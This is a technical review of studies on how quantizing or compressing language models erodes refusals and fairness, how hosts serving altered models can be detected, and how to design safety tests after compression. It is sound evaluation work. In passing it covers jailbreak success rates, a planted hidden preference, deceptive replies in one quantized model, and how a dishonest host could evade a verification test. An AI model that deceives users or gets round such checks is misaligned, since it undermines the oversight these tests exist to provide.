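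Automated labels can also understate damage, as the judges apparently did for Kharinaev and colleagues' 2-bit Llama and Kaya's 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B.

A high rate of agreement with people, such as the 92% that Kharinaev and colleagues report for their judge, does not show which way the judge's errors will skew a comparison. Suppose a judge mislabels 8% of the replies from each version of a model. For the original, half of the errors are harmful replies marked safe and half are safe replies marked harmful, so they cancel out and the measured rate of harmful replies is correct. For the compressed version, all of the errors are harmful replies marked safe, so the measured rate is eight points too low and a real rise of eight points would not appear in the results.

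## Automated safety tests run beside quality scores

Developers would not need separate safety tests if they could tell from quality scores whether a compressed model was still safe. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) checked this by running both kinds of test on compressed versions of six models with up to about seven billion weights. Some versions refused far fewer harmful requests than their baselines, although their quality scores had held steady or risen.

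### Stable quality, fewer refusals

The study covers 51 combinations of model and format. Six are baselines, 34 are GGUF versions ranging from 8 bits down to 2, and 11 are 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ.

To measure quality, Kadadekar gave each version 735 prompts, including requests for summaries, code and creative writing. BERTScore measured how close each reply was in meaning to a reference answer, and ROUGE-L measured how many words the two shared in the same order. A third score measured coherence. None of the three uses the probabilities that the tested model assigns to text. The 468 safety prompts came from AdvBench's harmful requests, TruthfulQA, BBQ and a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

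Kadadekar labels a version "hidden-danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points and its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition, including seven of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ. These are three of them:

| Version | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
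| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |

A team that ran safety tests only on versions that looked damaged in quality tests would probably have approved all three. The published changes in refusal rate are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each is based on 220 prompts. If so, the first version refused 150 fewer prompts and the third refused 27 fewer.

The 8.49-point rise in BERTScore is suspicious, because rounding is unlikely to improve a model's writing that much. The AWQ version of the same model gained almost as much (8.27 points), while its refusals fell by 61.82 points. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in others, apparently with only one baseline per model. A difference in how these programs format prompts could have changed both quality and refusals, so compression may not have caused the whole drop in refusals.

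The size of the losses also depends on how refusals are counted. The figures in the table appear to come from a program that looks for set phrases. Kadadekar also had a language model, Gemma 3 12B, label the replies. By its labels, refusal rates changed by at most 51.36 points in the GPTQ versions and at most 8.18 points in versions using the 3-bit format Q3_K_S. One of the nine hidden-danger versions, a Q3_K_S version of Llama-3.2-1B, would therefore not have met the 10-point threshold. For one version of Mistral-7B, the two methods gave refusal rates about 65 points apart.

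Claude Sonnet 4 then relabelled 11,470 of the items and agreed with Gemma on 89.9%. Kadadekar reports that the relabelling changed none of the hidden-danger classifications. But both judges are language models, and no humans labelled the replies.

Versions that lost refusals also tended to word their remaining refusals differently. Kadadekar's Refusal Template Stability Index scores this by combining changes in four features: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the number of different openings, how evenly refusals are spread across those openings, and the average refusal length. In the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, the share with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

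With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged 22 of the 45 compressed versions, including all nine hidden-danger ones and a tenth that narrowly missed the definition. A much simpler rule, flagging every AWQ, GPTQ, 3-bit and 2-bit version, would have flagged 23 and caught the same ten. Kadadekar also chose the index's weights and cutoff using these 45 versions, so the index is unproven as a way to decide which new models need full safety tests.

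### Why pooled correlations mislead

Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, calculating each pair's correlation across the compressed versions of each model. Every pair correlated positively in at least one model and negatively in another. BERTScore and refusals, for example, correlated positively in three models and negatively in the other three.

Pooling all the models into one correlation would hide this. Suppose three versions of model A score 70, 72 and 74 for quality and refuse 60%, 55% and 50% of harmful requests. Three versions of model B score 80, 82 and 84 and refuse 90%, 85% and 80%. Within each model, higher quality goes with fewer refusals, but the correlation across all six versions is +0.84 because model B is better at both. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The pooled figure would mislead a team choosing between versions of model A.

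The 36 splits are good evidence against a strong, universal link between quality and safety, but they do not show that the link reverses from one model to another. If quality and safety were unrelated, each correlation would be about equally likely to be positive or negative. All six models would then agree in only one pairing out of 32, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would split by chance. Each correlation is also based on only a few versions, most of which barely differ in refusals. Kadadekar accepts that the individual correlations are imprecise and relies mainly on the hidden-danger versions.

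*UNICOMP* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) found almost no pooled correlation between performance and safety in compressed models. It compared pruning, quantization and distillation on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the original. The study expressed each compressed model's scores as a percentage of the original's. The performance figures below are averages of the study's scores for knowledge, multilingual and cultural tasks, reasoning, and following instructions. The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests, and avoidance of needless refusals.

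| Method | Llama, performance | Llama, safety | Qwen, performance | Qwen, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning half the weights, Wanda | 66 | 101 | 87 | 77 |
| Pruning half the weights, SparseGPT | 74 | 101 | 83 | 78 |
| Quantization, AWQ 4-bit | 96 | 98 | 99 | 93 |
| Quantization, GPTQ 4-bit | 90 | 84 | 96 | 87 |
| Quantization, SmoothQuant 8-bit | 91 | 102 | 96 | 96 |
| Distillation, Minitron-Width | 67 | 84 | – | – |
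| Distillation, Low-Rank Clone | – | – | 84 | 72 |

Quantization preserved performance best, but no type of compression was always safest. Pruning half the weights left Llama's safety score intact but greatly reduced its performance. The same pruning cut Qwen's safety score by more than a fifth. GPTQ and distillation each lowered safety in both models.

Across all 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between performance and safety was −0.04, and von Rad and colleagues conclude that performance does not predict safety. With so few combinations, though, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.45. Calculated for each model from the published scores, the correlation is +0.20 for Llama and +0.24 for Qwen. It disappears when the models are combined because Llama lost more performance under compression and Qwen lost more safety. The correlations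 within each model are weak and could be due to chance, so they don't justify using performance as a substitute for safety tests.

Truthfulness, ethics and robustness to altered inputs followed performance more closely, with pooled correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. The correlations for fairness and privacy were 0.36 and 0.33, and neither was statistically significant.

### Perplexity compared with refusals

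Kadadekar based the quality measures on written replies. Xu and colleagues quantized the key-value cache instead of the weights, and compared refusals with perplexity in eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. A model computes a key and a value in every layer for each token it has read. It uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to retrieve information from them. The cache stores both so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token, but in long conversations the cache takes up most of the memory.

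The main safety measure was the share of requests refused by the original model that the compressed model complied with. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of these requests, while its perplexity hardly rose. Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 90.3%, but its perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, which was ample warning of a problem.

Models often lost refusals suddenly. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits. Llama-3.1 lost only 1.7% at 3 bits, even though its perplexity had risen to 31, so perplexity can give false alarms as well as miss real losses.

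The number of bits did not reliably predict safety either. In vLLM, which companies use to serve models, one 8-bit floating-point format turned 30.3% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals into compliance. Another turned 7.1%, and a simulated format with evenly spaced levels turned 0.2%.

This measure counts refusals that disappear but not new ones, and severe compression can cause both. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B largely lost the ability to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. It complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its refusal rate for safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

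Xu and colleagues also propose a diagnostic for choosing a remedy. The tester first quantizes one layer's cache at a time, using at least 50 harmful prompts, to find the layer where quantization removes the most refusals. The tester then quantizes that layer in two ways, once with a single scale for the whole layer and once with a separate scale for each channel (one position in the key or value). With 20 prompts, the two results give

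reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with one scale)

For example, if the model loses ten refusals with a single scale and two with separate scales, the reduction is 0.8. A high value suggests that outliers in other channels had made the scale too coarse for the channels that matter for refusal, so finer scales should help. If the value is low, the researchers recommend keeping the layer at 16 bits.

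The researchers report that the diagnostic identified the right remedy for all nine main models and one held-out model. In the best case, the remedy recovered 97% of the lost refusals. But 20 prompts give only a rough estimate. In the example, two more lost refusals with separate scales would lower the reduction to 0.6, below the 0.7 threshold for a high value. The researchers advise adding prompts when the result is close to a threshold.

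### Perplexity compared with bias

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, made a similar comparison for bias. They tested three chat models at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits on 12,148 ambiguous questions from BBQ. For example, a question might be whether a grandfather or his grandson struggled with a phone, when the passage gives no evidence for either. The correct answer is always that it is impossible to tell. Each model answered every question five times, with some random sampling.

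The researchers picked out the questions on which the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer, then counted how many got at least one such answer after compression.

| Model | Perplexity rise, 4-bit | Newly stereotyped, 4-bit | Perplexity rise, 3-bit | Newly stereotyped, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 2.2% | 27.5% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.5% | 3.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% |

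Mistral withstood compression best by perplexity, but at 3 bits it developed stereotyped answers on about three times as large a share of questions as Qwen did. The paper describes Mistral's 3-bit result as a 173-fold disparity, but 17.7 divided by 10.2 is 1.7. Even the correct ratio means little, because the first figure is a share of questions and the second is a rise in perplexity. Perplexity also showed the damage in some cases, since few developers would overlook a rise of 27.5% or 83.3%.

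Chance seems to have had little effect on which questions were counted as "newly stereotyped", even though a question needed only one stereotyped answer in five to qualify, which random sampling alone could produce. At 8 bits, where the models had hardly changed, at most 0.9% of the questions qualified. At 3 bits, the published averages imply that the models gave the stereotyped answer about 90% of the time on the questions that qualified.

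On questions where the 16-bit models had nearly always given the stereotyped answer, the rate changed in the opposite direction, falling from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. But the overall rate of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, so an ordinary bias score would have revealed the problem. The rate of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Replies that the researchers' software failed to read could have affected these rates, but the researchers did not report how many there were at each precision.

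### Studies that found little or no loss

Earlier research was more reassuring about quantization. Hong and colleagues (2024) tested compressed models on DecodingTrust, a set of trustworthiness benchmarks. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that Hong's team found quantization generally safer than pruning, and found that Llama 2 models kept or improved their fairness at 4 bits or more.

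Some of Al Hakim and colleagues' results contradict their claim that quantization consistently worsens fairness and safety. On StereoSet, a likelihood-scored test of stereotypes, all five quantized versions of Qwen-2.5-7B got a better combined score than the original. That score also rewards sensible language, so it does not measure bias alone.

Prasad and Pal (2026) found in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* that quantization usually had little effect on safety. They tested nine chat models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, using six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six language models judged about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, attack success (the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer) stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. It rose most clearly in SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before compression,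 from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Temperature affected safety results more than the number of bits did. At a temperature of 1, a measure of how often a model's safety decision changed reached 53.0% in the least stable case, even though average attack success can change only modestly. Quantization and high temperature generally did not worsen each other's effects.

Kadadekar's own results are also reassuring about the milder GGUF formats. None of the 22 versions with roughly 4 to 8 bits (Q4_K_M to Q8_0) was classed as hidden-danger, and by the judge's labels no refusal rate changed by more than 2.73 points. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M versions after the full set of safety checks, and does not recommend approving any format without testing.

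### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains part of the disagreement. In Kadadekar's tests, GPTQ lowered the refusal rate by 68 points for Llama-3.2-1B, 21 for Llama-3.2-3B and 12 for Mistral-7B. In the cache study, Qwen-2.5-7B lost most of its refusals at 4 bits, while the 72-billion-weight version did so only at 2 bits. But size cannot explain why Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits when Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size, did not. Prasad and Pal's result for SmolLM3-3B suggests that differences in safety training may matter more.

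**The compression method** matters too, but its name reveals little about the effect on safety. Both Kadadekar and Kaya tested Llama-3.2-3B with the same three methods:

| Version | Kadadekar, change in refusals (points) | Kaya, change in compliance with jailbreaks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | −22.7 | +1.0 (not significant) |
| GPTQ | −20.9 | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | no more than 2.7 either way | +2.5 (not significant) |

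Kadadekar and Kaya both found that Q4_K_M had little effect, but their GPTQ results differed. Kadadekar's GPTQ version refused much less often than its baseline, while Kaya's complied less often. Kaya used different software to make the AWQ and GPTQ versions, which would have produced different rounding errors, and compared versions running in the same software. The prompts and judges also differed, so the cause of the different GPTQ results cannot be identified from this comparison.

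**Calibration data** can greatly affect safety when the compression method also fine-tunes the model. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits with AQLM. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against the original model, 18.5% after fine-tuning on ten ordinary conversations, and 77.4% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. The last figure mostly reflects what the model learned from the harmful examples, not the effect of rounding.

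In the same paper, attack success rose by 12.6 points, from 29.8% for the original Llama to 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ version, when both were tested with comparable sampling settings chosen to weaken refusals. The paper's tables give 0.3% for the original, but that test did not use such settings, so comparing it with the AWQ result overstates the rise as 42.1 points.

The measured safety difference between a model and its compressed version can depend on the prompts. When Kaya gave Llama-3.2-3B and its default 4-bit version the same jailbreaks but started their replies with "Sure, here is", the 10.3-point difference in compliance shrank to 1.3 points and was no longer significant. Language may matter too, since Al Hakim and colleagues report larger safety losses in Korean and Arabic than in English.

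The choice of quality test affects whether a safety loss comes with a visible drop in quality. Agnihotri and colleagues found that deceptive replies became more common in the INT4 version of Qwen3-4B. Its quality stayed stable on their instruction-following test but dropped on their test of ordinary user requests.

How researchers count changes may matter just as much. The cache study counts lost refusals, and the main bias analysis counts newly stereotyped answers, so neither measure subtracts improvements. Prasad and Pal compare overall rates, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. For Kaya's Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-3B, the judge's label changed on 15.8% of the prompts, but the rate of harmful replies fell by only 1.2 points, which was not significant. These figures imply that about 7.3% of the prompts newly got a harmful reply and about 8.5% stopped getting one. Counting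 only new harmful replies would have made this version look less safe than the original.

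## What developers found in deployed models

Developers who run a model for the public can find faults too rare to affect a benchmark score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one in an 8-bit floating-point version of Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3. This version often matched the 16-bit model on standard benchmarks but occasionally produced corrupted responses.

This model's 16-bit weights did not fit in the memory of a machine with eight graphics chips, so Meta had a strong reason to compress it. The 8-bit version processed prompts up to 50% faster than the 16-bit version did on two machines.

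### How a date could corrupt a reply

The fault came from the scale used to round activations, which the software recalculated as the model ran. Meta found that hard-to-predict tokens, such as dates, can produce very large activations, which raise the scale and cause small activations to round to zero.

For example, one common 8-bit floating-point format can represent nonzero magnitudes from about 0.002 to 448. If the largest activation is 448, the scale is 1 and only values below about 0.001 become zero. If a date produces an activation of 44,800, the scale rises to 100 and everything below about 0.1 becomes zero. Capping the scale at 10 would reduce the outlier to 4,480 but preserve values down to about 0.01.

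Meta set its cap at 1,200. It also used a separate scale for each row of a matrix and did not quantize the attention layers or the network's first and last layers. The fault depended on the text, so a benchmark with few dates might never have triggered it.

Meta concluded that benchmarks were a poor check on quantization. Instead, it generated 100,000 responses using the 8-bit and 16-bit versions and compared the distributions of their reward-model scores. With the cap and the other changes in place, the two distributions were nearly the same.

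This test can reveal rare corruption if testers look at the lowest scores as well as the average. If one response in 1,000 is corrupted and scores five points below normal, the average falls by only 0.005 points, but 100,000 responses would include about 100 unusually low scores.

The test is much less suited to finding unsafe answers. If compression made the model give fluent, detailed answers to 50 dangerous requests, and the reward model scored them like any other good reply, the distribution of scores would hardly change. Comparing distributions also ignores which prompt produced which score, so losses on some prompts can cancel gains on others, as they do in accuracy scores. Meta published no rate for the corrupted responses and did not describe any as dangerous.

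Meta measured the effect of compression on its safety classifier, Llama Guard 3. At 8 bits, the share of harmful replies the classifier caught fell from 93.1% to 92.5% in English and from 80.5% to 78.5% in other languages. Outside English it also raised slightly fewer false alarms, so compression seems to have made it a little more lenient. A service that compresses its safety filter could therefore let more harmful replies through even if its chat model has not changed.

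### Complaints that came before the evaluations

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse replies. Anthropic began investigating in late August and found three faults in the systems that served the models. It described them in September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. None was deliberate compression, and the company states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

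A routing fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A separate configuration error made some tokens probable when they should have been very unlikely, so a few English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters.

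The remaining fault, in how the software selected tokens, is the most relevant to compression because it arose from a problem with numerical precision. The models calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but some later operations ran at 32 bits. Probabilities of 0.4008 and 0.4012 both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, so two tokens can tie at 16 bits but not at 32. Because of this mismatch, the software sometimes dropped the most probable token.

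Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround the following August, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed another bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks did not detect the problems users were reporting. The company attributes this partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. Jang and colleagues also cite recovery from mistakes to explain why their 4-bit agents' scores held steady. The case shows that a developer's evaluations can miss faults in text generation, but not how often compression causes them.

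A similar wave of complaints in 2026 had nothing to do with precision. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three product changes:

- In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays.
- A bug later that month repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, making it forgetful and repetitive.
- In April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, which worsened the model's programming.

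Neither Anthropic's staff nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in scores on one of them.

Users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex programming tasks. These resemble the symptoms of severe compression, but *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* links them to running the model under heavy load.

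Complaints like these can alert a developer to a fault, but they reveal little about its cause or frequency. Users know which product they are using and may have read other people's complaints, so their judgements are not blinded. Most satisfied users report nothing, and no comparison group received an unchanged service. Anthropic's figure of 16% is the share of requests sent to the wrong servers, not the share of replies that got worse. The complaints were all about worse answers in general, so they provide no evidence that the faults made the models less safe.

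### Hosts that serve someone else's model

Many companies host open models and charge customers to use them. A customer usually sees only the text that comes back, so a host could serve a compressed version under the original's name.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI began checking hosts after users reported unreliable tool calls (commands to other software) from its Kimi K2 models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those of the official service. One measure is an F1 score for whether the host makes a tool call on the same requests:

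F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. Even the official service averaged only 84% when Moonshot tested it repeatedly, because replies vary at random, so Moonshot accepts scores above 80%. The other measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format.

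These are some of the results for one Kimi K2 version in November 2025:

| Service or software | F1 score | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 100% |
| Together | at least 80% | 71.96% |
| vLLM (open-source software) | at least 80% | 76.00% |
| SGLang (open-source software) | at least 80% | 73.13% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Nebius made 644 tool calls while the official service made 1,274, a difference customers would probably notice. But the table does not show that any host had compressed the model. Together's formatting score was close to those of two widely used open-source programs, which suggests a shared software problem. Moonshot AI advises hosts to update their software and add a tool that forces the model to follow the required format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging the same model's tool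 calls, recommends updating the chat template, the text pattern that marks who is speaking in a conversation.

Moonshot released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from incorrect sampling settings, so Moonshot now checks those settings first. A later test uses difficult mathematics problems with replies of up to 98,304 tokens, because short benchmarks can hide damage from quantization. This fits the evidence that errors can build up in long solutions. However, the announcement gives a score only for Moonshot's own service, so it does not show how well the test detects a host serving a quantized model.

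### Testing whether two services write the same text

A customer can also check a host without an answer key. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several sampled replies to each prompt from the host and from a trusted copy of the model. They measure the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which their characters match, then calculate

distance = similarity within the trusted copy + similarity within the host − 2 × similarity between the two

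Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 30% of positions on average, two from the host match at 34%, and a reply from one and a reply from the other match at 28%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.28, or 0.08. If both services ran the same model in the same way, the expected distance would be zero. The tester can find out how large a distance could arise by chance by shuffling the replies between the two groups many times and recalculating the distance each time.

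In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected changes such as quantization and hidden watermarks at a median rate of 77.4%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The researchers then tested 31 services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per test. Eleven services produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision.

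The test did not identify the cause. Together's services passed every test, even though the company disclosed that it quantized models. Its quantization may have changed the replies too little to detect, especially since comparing characters instead of tokens makes the test less sensitive. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.

As with flips and KL divergence, a large distance does not necessarily mean worse answers. On a programming test, differences in distance accounted for only 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between services.

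Some compressed models are much easier to detect than others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier, using replies collected by Gao and colleagues, could tell 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 from the original almost perfectly, but did no better than chance with the 8-billion-weight model.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared six third-party services for a DeepSeek model with the official one. On 12 fixed prompts, all six gave distributions of replies that differed significantly from the official service's, while a repeat test of the official service showed no difference. The only service labelled as 8-bit had the smallest average difference of the six, so the size of the difference did not indicate compression.

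The differences also had little connection with accuracy on a multiple-choice science test. The service with the largest occasional deviations completed 82.6% of the shortest computer tasks and 13.6% of the longest. Wu and colleagues suggest that rare deviations may do more harm in long tasks, but long tasks are usually harder on any service, and the gap between this service and the others did not grow steadily with task length.

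Different settings can also make an unchanged model look as if it has been swapped for another. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that system prompts, the standing instructions given to a chat model, can change its replies enough to cause a false alarm.

### Replaying the host's random choices

More sensitive tests control the randomness in sampling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that many programs choose each token by adding random noise to the logits and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a random-number generator started from a value called a seed. A tester who has the model's weights and the host's seed can recreate the noise and work out which token the original model would have chosen.

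Suppose the original model's logits are 5.0 for "mat" and 4.8 for "floor", and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 5.1 and 5.3, so the original model would write "floor". If compression changes the logits to 5.2 and 4.6, the same noise gives totals of 5.3 and 5.1, and the host writes "mat". The tester records a gap of 0.2, which is the original model's total for "floor" minus its total for "mat". When the tokens match, the gap is zero.

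Harmless differences between chips also cause small gaps, so the tester averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that from runs of the uncompressed model. Most tokens still match under mild compression, so a single reply may contain little evidence of it.

The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a batch of text from the altered model gets a higher score than one from the unaltered model. With 300 tokens, AUC exceeded 0.999 for 4-bit models. Detecting an 8-bit cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A more sensitive version compares short numerical summaries of the model's internal activations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but the host has to record and send the summaries.

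A test based on average log-likelihood was easier to defeat than DiFR. The researchers adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its text had the same average likelihood as the original model's. The likelihood test then did little better than chance, while DiFR still detected the compression.

DiFR works only if the tester has the model's weights, so customers cannot use it on closed models. It also needs the host's seed and sampling method, unless the tester requests greedy generation, which involves no random choice. But a dishonest host could run the original model for greedy requests and a compressed one for everything else.

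If a host passes DiFR on ordinary traffic, it is probably running something very close to the original model, so the original's safety results should largely apply to it. Failing does not show that a host is less safe, because DiFR does not measure refusals or bias.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B, using greedy generation and about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score was close to the 16-bit model's, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference.

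## Test designs that detect safety losses after compression

A team can test whether compression has made a model less safe by having the baseline and compressed models answer the same prompts, then labelling the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The five steps below set up this comparison, and each guards against a different error.

### Step 1: Test the version that users will get

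A 16-bit model and each of its 4-bit copies need separate safety tests. Masud and Shefa (2026) demonstrated this in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* by planting a harmless preference in Qwen2.5-7B. They told one copy of the model to prefer pandas, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained other copies on those numbers. Although this training data contained no references to pandas, the trained copies named the panda as their favourite animal with a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for control copies trained on numbers from an ordinary model.

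The researchers then compressed all the copies to 4 bits with two methods, HQQ and NF4, and calculated how much of the preference remained:

relative strength = (trained − control, after compression) / (trained − control, at 16 bits)

For one trained copy, the strength of the preference was (60.9 − 16.9) / (53.1 − 17.3), or 1.23, after HQQ compression and (27.9 − 18.1) / (53.1 − 17.3), or 0.27, after NF4. HQQ strengthened the preference and NF4 removed most of it, although their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. Shuffling HQQ's errors among neighbouring weights produced strengths from 0.22 to 1.58.

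The study tested one model and one preference, and measured only the first word of each answer. When the researchers taught the preference openly, with text about pandas, neither method changed it by more than 4% in the same comparison, but HQQ strengthened the preference by up to 19% when the model's output layer was also compressed. Developers usually teach refusals openly too, so refusals may be more stable than this hidden preference. Compression can still affect them, though, since Kaya found that the pattern of rounding errors also affected compliance with harmful requests.

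Compressing a model again with the same method can also change the results. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, made 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ versions using five samples of calibration text. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher. The differences were small and concerned accuracy, but they show that a safety result applies only to the compressed file that was tested.

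The chat template, system prompt, sampling settings and serving software should also match the release. Kaya fixed the date that Llama's template inserts into each prompt, so that every version received the same text. Some software changes do little harm. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tested a technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the main model checks them. Under strict checking, the wording changed in 267 of 2,859 replies, but the safety label changed in only 10.

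### Step 2: Use the same prompts and measure ordinary variation

The prompts should include harmful requests, harmless requests, and borderline requests that only sound dangerous. If all the prompts were harmful, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The harmless and borderline prompts can also reveal whether a model refuses less often after compression. In Kaya's tests, 4-bit quantization lowered Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks from 21.0% to 12.4%, although the model's compliance with harmful jailbreaks did not change significantly.

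Teams need to test models in every language they serve. An, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial chatbots the same 25 questions in English and Traditional Chinese (*Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*). A panel of clinicians judged five of DeepSeek-V3.2's Chinese answers unsafe and none of its English ones. It was the safest of the four in English and the least safe in Chinese, though 25 questions are too few for a reliable ranking.

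Some prompts should stay unused until the final test. Kaya explored the models' behaviour on 200 jailbreak prompts, then tested the models on 400 new ones. 4-bit quantization seemed to make Qwen3-4B much more compliant on the first set, but on the new prompts the increase in compliance shrank to 3.8 percentage points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Before comparing the two versions, the team should compare the baseline with itself. If replies are sampled randomly, two baseline runs show how much the labels vary without compression. Under greedy generation, two identical runs may match exactly, as they did for all 100 prompts that Kaya repeated with each of two models. Kaya therefore used 8-bit versions as a reference. Their labels differed from the baseline's on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, while the overall rates of harmful replies changed by no more than 1.2 points.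 An 8-bit version is an imperfect substitute for a second baseline run because 8-bit quantization can change refusals, as it did for SmolLM2-1.7B.

The marking rules must also stay the same. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's replies, the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Step 3: Screen cheaply, but always test safety

KL divergence, flips and perplexity can identify broken compressed models before anyone labels replies for safety. Kaya excluded a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B that had lost 9.3 nats of log-likelihood per token, which multiplied its perplexity by about 11,000. Reviewers can use changes in refusal wording, which Kadadekar's index measures, and unusually low reward-model scores to choose which replies to read first.

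Every compressed version should be tested for safety, however well it does on these measures, because they can miss damage even to ordinary quality. In one of Kaplan's pilot tests, a model that skipped some of its layers wrote a looping reply with a perplexity of 1.151, lower than the original reply's 1.239, because repetition is easy to predict.

Measurements of a model's internals cannot replace safety tests. Both of Masud and Shefa's compression methods preserved over 99% of the weight change that had created a preference for pandas, yet the preference was more than four times as strong after one method as after the other. Kaya measured how far models moved along an internal direction associated with refusal, and found that several altered versions of Qwen2.5-3B moved nearly as far as the 4-bit version did without becoming more compliant.

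### Step 4: Check the automated judge on both versions

An automated judge can label thousands of replies, but its error rate may differ between the original and compressed models, which can hide a real safety loss or make one appear where none exists. People should therefore label a random sample of replies from each model, and the team should use these labels to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model.

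The sample that people check must include replies that the judge marked as safe. Suppose the judge marks 400 of the compressed model's replies as safe, and people check 100 of these at random and find none unsafe. The true unsafe rate among the 400 could still be about 3%, or 12 replies.

Replies also need to be long enough to judge. Kaya's labels disagreed with the judge's on 27.9% of replies that reached the 128-token limit, but on only 12.9% of those that ended earlier. Abbas and colleagues used a 64-token limit in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. When they raised it to 256 for two models, at most three keyword labels changed for each model at each precision. This is only slightly reassuring, because their keyword detector checked just the first 200 characters, so it could not detect harmful content later in a reply.

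### Step 5: Have people label shuffled replies

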